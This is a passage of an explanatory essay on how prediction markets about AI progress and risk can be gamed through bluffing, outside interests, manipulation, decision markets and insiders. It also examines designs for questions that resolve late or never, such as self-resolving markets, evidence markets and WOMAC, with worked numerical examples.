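| Trading second | 34.7 | 12.6 |

A trader who knows about one of the plans gains by waiting for the other trader to go first, because the plans are worth more in combination. The tests partly repeat each other, so whoever trades first takes most of the reward.

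Many AI questions will fit neither case. For example, testers who use the same prompts share mistakes, and labs respond to each other's plans. Gao and colleagues show that some of these mixed cases have an honest equilibrium, but they don't give a general rule. In a laboratory experiment, Jian and Sami confirmed the predicted behaviour when traders knew the order of play in advance. Traders on a public exchange don't know that order.

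*Gaming Prediction Markets* also proposes a remedy, the discounted LMSR, which multiplies gains and losses by a factor that shrinks as trading goes on. If traders' signals are unconditionally independent, the price approaches the one that would reflect everyone's information, with an error that shrinks exponentially. In the example of the two labs, paying Alice's second trade at half the normal rate would reduce her bluffing from one time in three to one in fifteen.

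In the model, traders have all their information at the start. But evidence about AI progress arrives over months or years, so a discount would also reduce the reward for reporting that evidence promptly and honestly.

### Trading to move the price

Some people care more about the market price than their trading profit. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues give the example of a vaccine maker trading in a market on the severity of the next flu season. If the government uses the price to decide how many doses to buy, the company gains from a high price regardless of what it knows about flu.

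An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose a market forecasts whether its new model will pass a safety audit. The chance starts at 50%, and the developer and one other trader each have a test that is right 80% of the time. The developer trades first. Suppose also that b = 100 and that investors' reactions are worth 300 times the final price to the developer, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 30.

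For a developer with a bad result, the honest report is 0.2. Reporting 0.8 instead lowers its expected trading profit by 83, but if the other trader believes the report, the final price is 0.44 higher on average, which is worth 132 to the developer. Because lying would be profitable if it were believed, the other trader has no reason to believe a report of 0.8.

A developer with a good result can solve this by reporting about 0.895. A developer with a bad result would lose 132 in expected trading profit by making the same report, as much as it could gain by being believed. A developer with a good result loses only 3.9, because the report is close to its true belief. The other trader can therefore infer the developer's test result from the exaggerated report and move the price to the right level.

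This works only if a developer with good news is willing to push the price further than one with bad news would, and if everyone knows that the developer has the outside interest and how large it is. Even then, the market also has equilibria in which information is lost.

If traders know only that there is some chance of such an interest, and the interest is large enough, Chen and her co-authors prove that no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information. Someone with good news and no outside interest will report 0.8, and a developer with bad news can make the same report, so other traders can't tell the two apart. In the audit example, this happens once a price rise from 0 to 1 is worth more than about 189 to the developer, which is less than three times the 69.3 that the sponsor can lose. An AI company that is raising money could easily have far more than that at stake.

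The paper's results suggest that a company trading under its own name would do less harm than an anonymous account, though the paper does not apply them to AI. The anonymous account could belong to an employee, an investor, or a campaigner who wants to raise or lower public worry about AI. A rule that made traders disclose their interests would help most if they also had to disclose the size of those interests.

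An investor can also distort a price without wanting to influence anyone. A shareholder in a chip company might buy "no" on an AI milestone as insurance against a slowdown. This would lower the price even if the shareholder expected AI to reach the milestone.

### How long does a false price last?

Rasooly and Rozzi tested price manipulation on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024 (*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, 2025). They chose 817 markets and randomly raised the price of each by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. Their bets reflected no information about the question, and each cost at most 200 mana, then worth $2.

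The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8). On average, then, the bets moved each price by 5 points, and nearly 3 points of that remained after 60 days.

Busier markets recovered faster. In the first week, 51% of the gap closed in markets with some trading in the day before the bet, compared with 19% in the rest. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the gap closed, compared with 23% on other questions. An outside forecast may have helped traders recognise a wrong price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

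AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets, but Rasooly and Rozzi give no separate result for it. They left out questions that would resolve after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate, so the experiment did not cover long-range AI forecasts. They also made only one bet in each market, while a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly.

Real money did not prevent the effect. In 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, trades that moved prices by 4 points cost an average of $15.72. The gap fell from 8 points to 4.6 in six days.

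However, Chen, Gao and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators did not make the market less accurate. Half of the participants received a bonus for higher prices. Everyone knew that such people were present, but not who they were, and the other participants responded by accepting lower prices.

The two results are compatible if traders correct for a bias they expect but follow price changes they can't explain. Nobody had warned the Manifold traders about random bets, and a sudden price change could have meant that someone had new information. The experiments also differed in their trading rules, size and duration, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. If it is right, a forecast of AI risk is most vulnerable to manipulation when nobody suspects it.

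### When a policy follows the price

Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions as well as forecasts. A decision market has a separate conditional market for each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others. A government considering a pause in AI development could open one market on the chance of a good outcome if development pauses and another on the chance of a good outcome if it continues.

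A market used to choose a policy can reward lying even if traders don't care which policy is chosen. Suppose the government chooses the option with the higher forecast, and bets on the other option are cancelled. The markets put the chance of a good outcome at 80% with a pause and 60% without, but the last trader believes the correct figures are 80% and 70%. If she only raises the second forecast to 70%, the government pauses, her bet is cancelled and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the forecast for a pause below 70%, the government does not pause. Her false bet is cancelled, and her honest one has an expected profit of 2.2 when the liquidity parameter b is 100. By her own estimate, her false bet has lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 70%.

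The percentages come from an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, in which a manager is choosing between two software developers. The paper proves that no payment rule can make honesty every trader's best strategy unless every option has some chance of being chosen, regardless of the forecasts. It also gives a rule that works, which divides the usual payment by the probability the chosen option had of being chosen. Payments for an unlikely option are then rare but large, so traders gain nothing by steering the decision.

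The rule becomes expensive when an option is unlikely. Suppose the government leaves a 1% chance that it will not pause. The rule then multiplies all payments in the "no pause" market by 100. If that market opened at 50%, the sponsor's maximum loss on it rises from 69.3 to 6,931. The trader who raises the forecast from 60% to 70% still has an expected profit of 2.2, but she has a 99% chance of receiving nothing and must be able to cover a loss of 2,877. If the government cuts the chance of not pausing to 0.1%, the payments become ten times larger.

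The government must also be willing to follow the draw, even though one time in a hundred this would mean adopting the policy that traders had forecast to be worse. It is hard to imagine a government doing this with a decision about catastrophic risk, and if traders expected it to back out, the incentive to lie would return. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) studies a version based on trading contracts.

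A decision maker can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that payments can then lead the expert to recommend the option the decision maker would prefer. For example, the government could pay the expert 100 if the outcome is good. An expert who believes a good outcome is 80% likely with a pause and 70% likely without one expects 80 from recommending a pause and 70 from recommending against it. However, the government hears from only one person.

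All these results assume that the forecasters have no stake in the decision. But many of the people who know most about a possible pause work for companies that it would affect. Craig Boutilier designed payments that compensate experts for such interests. The decision maker has to know what each option is worth to the expert to set these payments, which could be enormous for a large AI company.

### Traders who can change the answer

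Some AI contracts settle on events that a company controls. If a contract pays when a company releases a model by the end of the month, an executive who can delay the launch by a day can decide the outcome.

In an LMSR, someone who bets on an outcome at price p and then brings it about can earn up to b·ln(1/p). With b = 100, that is 69 for an outcome priced at 50%, 230 at 10% and 461 at 1%. The more confident other traders are that a launch will happen on time, the more the executive can earn by delaying it. The sponsor's loss is capped, so any profit above that cap comes from the traders who bet on an on-time launch.

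On an order book, the gain depends on how much other people are willing to bet. A large company would hardly change its plans for the few thousand dollars available on the favourite in a daily leaderboard question, but an employee might be tempted. A company can affect the result by choosing which version of a model to submit and when, and traders can affect it by voting if the ranking depends on users' votes.

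In 2009, Shi and colleagues proposed scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts without rewarding forecasters for harmful actions. A sponsor can use such rules to set what it pays, but they can't stop someone from betting on another exchange.

Many insiders know about a launch but can't change it, and the case for letting them trade is much stronger. *Gaming Prediction Markets* opens with a company that asks its staff to bet on whether a product will launch on time. If a public market puts the chance of a launch at 40% and an engineer knows the date is settled, the engineer's trade makes the forecast more accurate.

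On a public exchange, however, the engineer's profit comes from other traders, who may leave or offer worse prices if they expect to lose to insiders. An insider who alone knows something may also reveal it slowly, because trading on it a little at a time can earn more. The company also loses control of its secrets. An internal market avoids some of these problems because the employer pays for the information and can keep the price private, but then the public doesn't get the forecast.

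False trades can also be more convincing when a market may include insiders. Traders who think a sudden price change may come from someone inside an AI lab have good reason to follow it, and a manipulator can exploit that. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a 5-point push to the price, varying how much traders learned from the price. About 40% of the push eventually disappeared when traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, but none of it did when they relied on the price completely.

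## What can be done when an AI question resolves late, by judgement or never?

A market pays for accuracy only once the answer is known, and a long wait makes that payment worth less. The trader who spends 91.6 to move an LMSR price from 0.5 to 0.8 expects a profit of 19.3, or 21%. If the market takes five years to resolve, the same money would earn more in savings at 4% a year.

She could make a smaller trade instead. On a question that resolves in ten years, she does best to stop buying at 0.54, because above that price a contract is worth less to her than the savings. On a twelve-year question, she does best to buy nothing. A larger subsidy doesn't help, because b doesn't affect the price at which she stops. Paying interest on open positions does, and Kalshi began doing so in 2024, followed by Polymarket for selected long-dated markets in 2025. But people who expect AI to advance quickly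 may also expect AI shares to earn far more than the interest, so they could still prefer to keep their money elsewhere. Play money avoids this cost, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) point out in *Self-resolving information markets* that traders' attention also fades when a question stays open for years.

A contract on human extinction has a worse problem, because nobody could enjoy the winnings from "yes". Lehmann (2025) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that people who can collect a reward only if a disaster doesn't happen have a strong incentive to report zero risk. Even so, the price of "yes" might not fall to zero. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today, so few people would pay 95 cents for a "no" contract even if they were sure of winning. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the risk from a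 "yes" price of 5%.

Some questions have no resolution date. "Which model is better at this task?" can be answered only once someone decides what counts as evidence and how much is enough. If the only obstacle is cost, a sponsor can ask for forecasts of ten expensive evaluations and run one of them, chosen at random. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts as long as there is some chance they will be checked. When no check is possible, the sponsor must score forecasts against something else.

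### Paying against the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use a later forecast in place of the outcome in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, combines them with private information and reports a new probability. After every report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment based on the final forecast, r:

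b × [r·ln(new/old) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))]

"Old" and "new" are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the forecaster's report. The formula is the usual LMSR payment averaged over both answers, with r as the chance of "yes". With b = 100, a forecaster who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 33.1 if the final forecast is 0.9 and loses 8.5 if it is 0.6.

Forecasters too close to the end get a flat fee because a score could reward them for lying. If the very next report decided a forecaster's payment, she could gain by exaggerating, because two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two cautious ones. If her report were hidden from the next person, she would instead shade her forecast towards the starting probability, since she would expect someone without her information to be closer to it. Putting enough people in between solves both problems, because each brings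 fresh evidence that dilutes the effect of an earlier lie. Nobody can then gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

The paper gives a formula for how many people are enough to guarantee honesty. If everyone has a test that is right 80% of the time, six people are enough. If some people's tests are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to about 180. Fewer may be enough in practice, but it would be hard to attract anywhere near 180 people to an obscure AI question. The DARPA markets on social science attracted 39 traders.

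Forecasters could also all repeat the same number, but then nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast, so they would earn nothing from their reports. They could expect to earn more by reporting honestly.

### When forecasters keep disagreeing

The proof assumes that each person reports once, that signals are conditionally independent and that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Under these assumptions, people who see each other's forecasts soon agree.

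Forecasters of AI risk can still disagree widely after long discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger also works, ran a tournament on existential risk in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) exchanged arguments for months. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a smaller study that the institute published in 2024, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent weeks examining their disagreement. Their final median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively.

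When forecasters disagree in this way, a self-resolving market rewards them for reporting the final forecast they expect, rather than their own belief about the question. Suppose an expert puts the probability at 3% and thinks the last forecaster is equally likely to be an expert who agrees with her or a superforecaster who sticks to 0.38%. Her best report is about 1.7%, which neither group believes.

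The institute's tournament used a related method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that would resolve too late to score. It rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some received flat pay, some earned more for matching the outcomes, and some earned more for predicting what superforecasters had said. The last group was significantly more accurate than the people on flat pay and about as accurate as those scored on outcomes. However, Lehmann objects that participants may have thought superforecasters were much more accurate than themselves. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when two equally skilled groups predict each other. Nor does it show which group's forecasts people should be asked to predict for AI extinction, where the choice would change the best report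 by a factor of eight.

Short-range results are a weak basis for choosing between estimates of long-run risk, because individual accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had no clear relation to those estimates. When the institute checked the early AI questions in 2025, experts had done better than superforecasters. On four measures of progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For one of these, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The long-run risk estimates also predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

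Few experiments have tested self-resolving markets directly. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had six people trade in two sets of markets, identical except that one set paid out on real outcomes and the other resolved itself. They traded in much the same way in both. This fits the hypothesis that traders who need to guess each other's bets will take the question at face value, but six people are far too few to establish it. In a comparative study, Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that self-resolving markets could be as accurate as ordinary ones.

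In a less encouraging 2014 experiment by Alice Gao, Chen and others, online workers played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and workers on a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann notes that the players had many rounds to learn this and that honesty took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can check and does not yet recommend using them, because the evidence is weak and participants rarely understand how the payments work.

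### Paying people to explain themselves

Forecasters who see only each other's numbers can't tell how much of their evidence overlaps. Suppose half of each person's evidence is shared by everyone and half is private. Ten forecasts without reasons are then worth only 1.8 independent ones, by the same formula that limited pools of similar AI models. If all ten people explain their reasons, a reader can count the shared half once and add the ten private halves, so the group is worth 5.5 independent forecasts.

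In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), again including Chen, propose a way to reward experts for these explanations. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, who updates a public forecast after each report. Each expert's reward depends on how much that update improved the forecast's logarithmic score. This reward alone gives experts no reason to explain their forecasts, because a supervisor who trusts an expert's number would make the same update without an explanation. The supervisor must therefore commit to ignoring any report that lacks one.

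That commitment may be hard to keep when a well-informed expert gives a forecast without an explanation. Experts also have some freedom to invent reasons, as long as the reasons support the forecast they believe. The paper suggests also rewarding experts for the supervisor's later accuracy, since only the true explanation lets later experts build on it properly.

The authors suggest that a language model could act as the supervisor. They also propose a self-resolving version, in which the supervisor's final forecast replaces the outcome, and connect it to AI alignment, where people need to judge AI systems' work without knowing the right answer. These proposals are all theoretical. Explanations can prevent double counting, but they don't give people the same starting assumptions. The institute's worried and sceptical participants explained their views for weeks and still disagreed widely.

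### Letting the evidence settle the question

In June 2026, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, including Chen, proposed a market that buys evidence as well as forecasts. The running example in their paper, *Evidence Markets*, is a contest over which language model is best at some task, where a piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer.

The market is an LMSR in which b falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who submits evidence and a new forecast receives

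b_new·ln(new) − b_old·ln(old)

where "new" and "old" are again the probabilities given to the outcome that occurred. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller b_new raises the payment. If the trader reports honestly, the expected payment has two parts:

(usual LMSR profit at b_old) + (b_old − b_new) × H

H is the entropy of the new forecast, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0.693 at a forecast of 0.5 and falls to zero at certainty. If b drops from 100 to 90 while the forecast stays at 0.5, the trader earns 10 × 0.693 = 6.9 for the evidence, whatever the outcome. If she believes the probability is 0.8 and also moves the forecast there, she expects to earn 19.3 for the forecast and 5.0 for the evidence.

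The sponsor can still lose at most 69.3, because both payments come out of the same subsidy. Paying for evidence therefore leaves less money to reward later forecasts. Once b has fallen to 10, correcting a price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns only 1.9, and a manipulator can move the price cheaply.

In the version with contracts and an automated market maker, people who submit only evidence receive their money once the market has verified that evidence, without waiting for the question to resolve. This could make the design useful for distant AI risks, although the paper doesn't discuss that use. The reward would be small for unlikely disasters, because at a price of 0.01 a drop in b from 100 to 90 earns only about 0.5. As a side effect, the same drop raises a price of 0.80 to 0.82, even when the new evidence supports a lower price.

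An outside event can resolve the market if there is one. Otherwise the market closes after a set number of pieces of evidence, and each model's score is the share of questions it answered correctly. A lottery then picks the winner, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the lottery favours models with higher scores. At a temperature of 1, a model that scores 0.8 has only a 55% chance of winning against one that scores 0.6.

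The lottery is there because traders might hide questions that their favourite model gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that the effect of hiding evidence shrinks as the temperature rises. In a contest between two models at a temperature of 1, a trader with 5% of all the evidence can shift each model's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The guarantee about money is much looser. With b = 100, the paper's formula limits this trader's gain from withholding to 35, about five times the 6.9 in the earlier example, though the real gain may be far below that limit. Lowering the limit to 1 would require a temperature of about 21, and the better model would then win only 50.2% of the time, making the resolution almost random.

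Sponsors could ignore the lottery and look at the scores directly, as the paper suggests, but then the price adds little. At a temperature of 1, a trader who correctly moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 expects to earn 0.5, so most of the money would go to people who supply test questions.

Those people have their own ways to cheat. The proposed quality score divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that succeed, so a question that only one of four models can answer scores 3. An AI company could generate thousands of questions that suit its own model. The limit on withholding offers little protection against this, because it weakens as one trader's share of the evidence grows and covers only evidence that traders already hold.

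A language model decides whether to accept each question. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on an appeal, but the same model decides the appeal. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that this judge is a single point of failure, and the risk seems especially serious if the judge is related to one of the models in the contest. Hossain and colleagues have not tested the design or settled how it could work on an order book, which Kalshi and Polymarket use.

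### Choosing the best forecaster

Tournaments often give prizes only to the top forecasters, which can reward people for misreporting their beliefs even when every question resolves. If a hundred forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance and all say so, each has a 1% chance of winning a one-question contest. If one of them says 71% instead, that person wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Adding more questions reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

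In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the randomness of outcomes. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores very badly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty would be an equilibrium if a contest could score people against the true probabilities. Nobody can observe these, so WOMAC estimates them from the average forecast of the most accurate other participants, roughly the top 5%. If those peers said 4%, the forecaster who said 6% scores well.

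WOMAC still needs real outcomes to identify the most accurate participants. A tournament could perhaps identify them on AI questions that have already resolved, then use their forecasts to score other forecasts about 2100. This would go beyond the paper, which assumes that the questions are alike. The Forecasting Research Institute's findings on short-range accuracy are a reason to doubt that it would work.

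The paper tests WOMAC on 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and on 304 people and 58 questions from an IARPA competition. The researchers repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone both ways, and checked which score better predicted people's ordinary accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC did better in both datasets, but its advantage was smaller in the IARPA data. In the blog's contest, the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew. The paper shows the correlations only in graphs. Past data can't show whether WOMAC would make people more honest.

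The method works poorly when good forecasters are wrong together, as most were about the Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose the most accurate participants give an AI milestone a 5% chance, one person gives it 60%, and it happens. Measured against the outcome, that person's squared error is 0.16 and the others' is 0.90. Under WOMAC, the errors are 0.30 and zero, so the person closest to the outcome gets the worse score.
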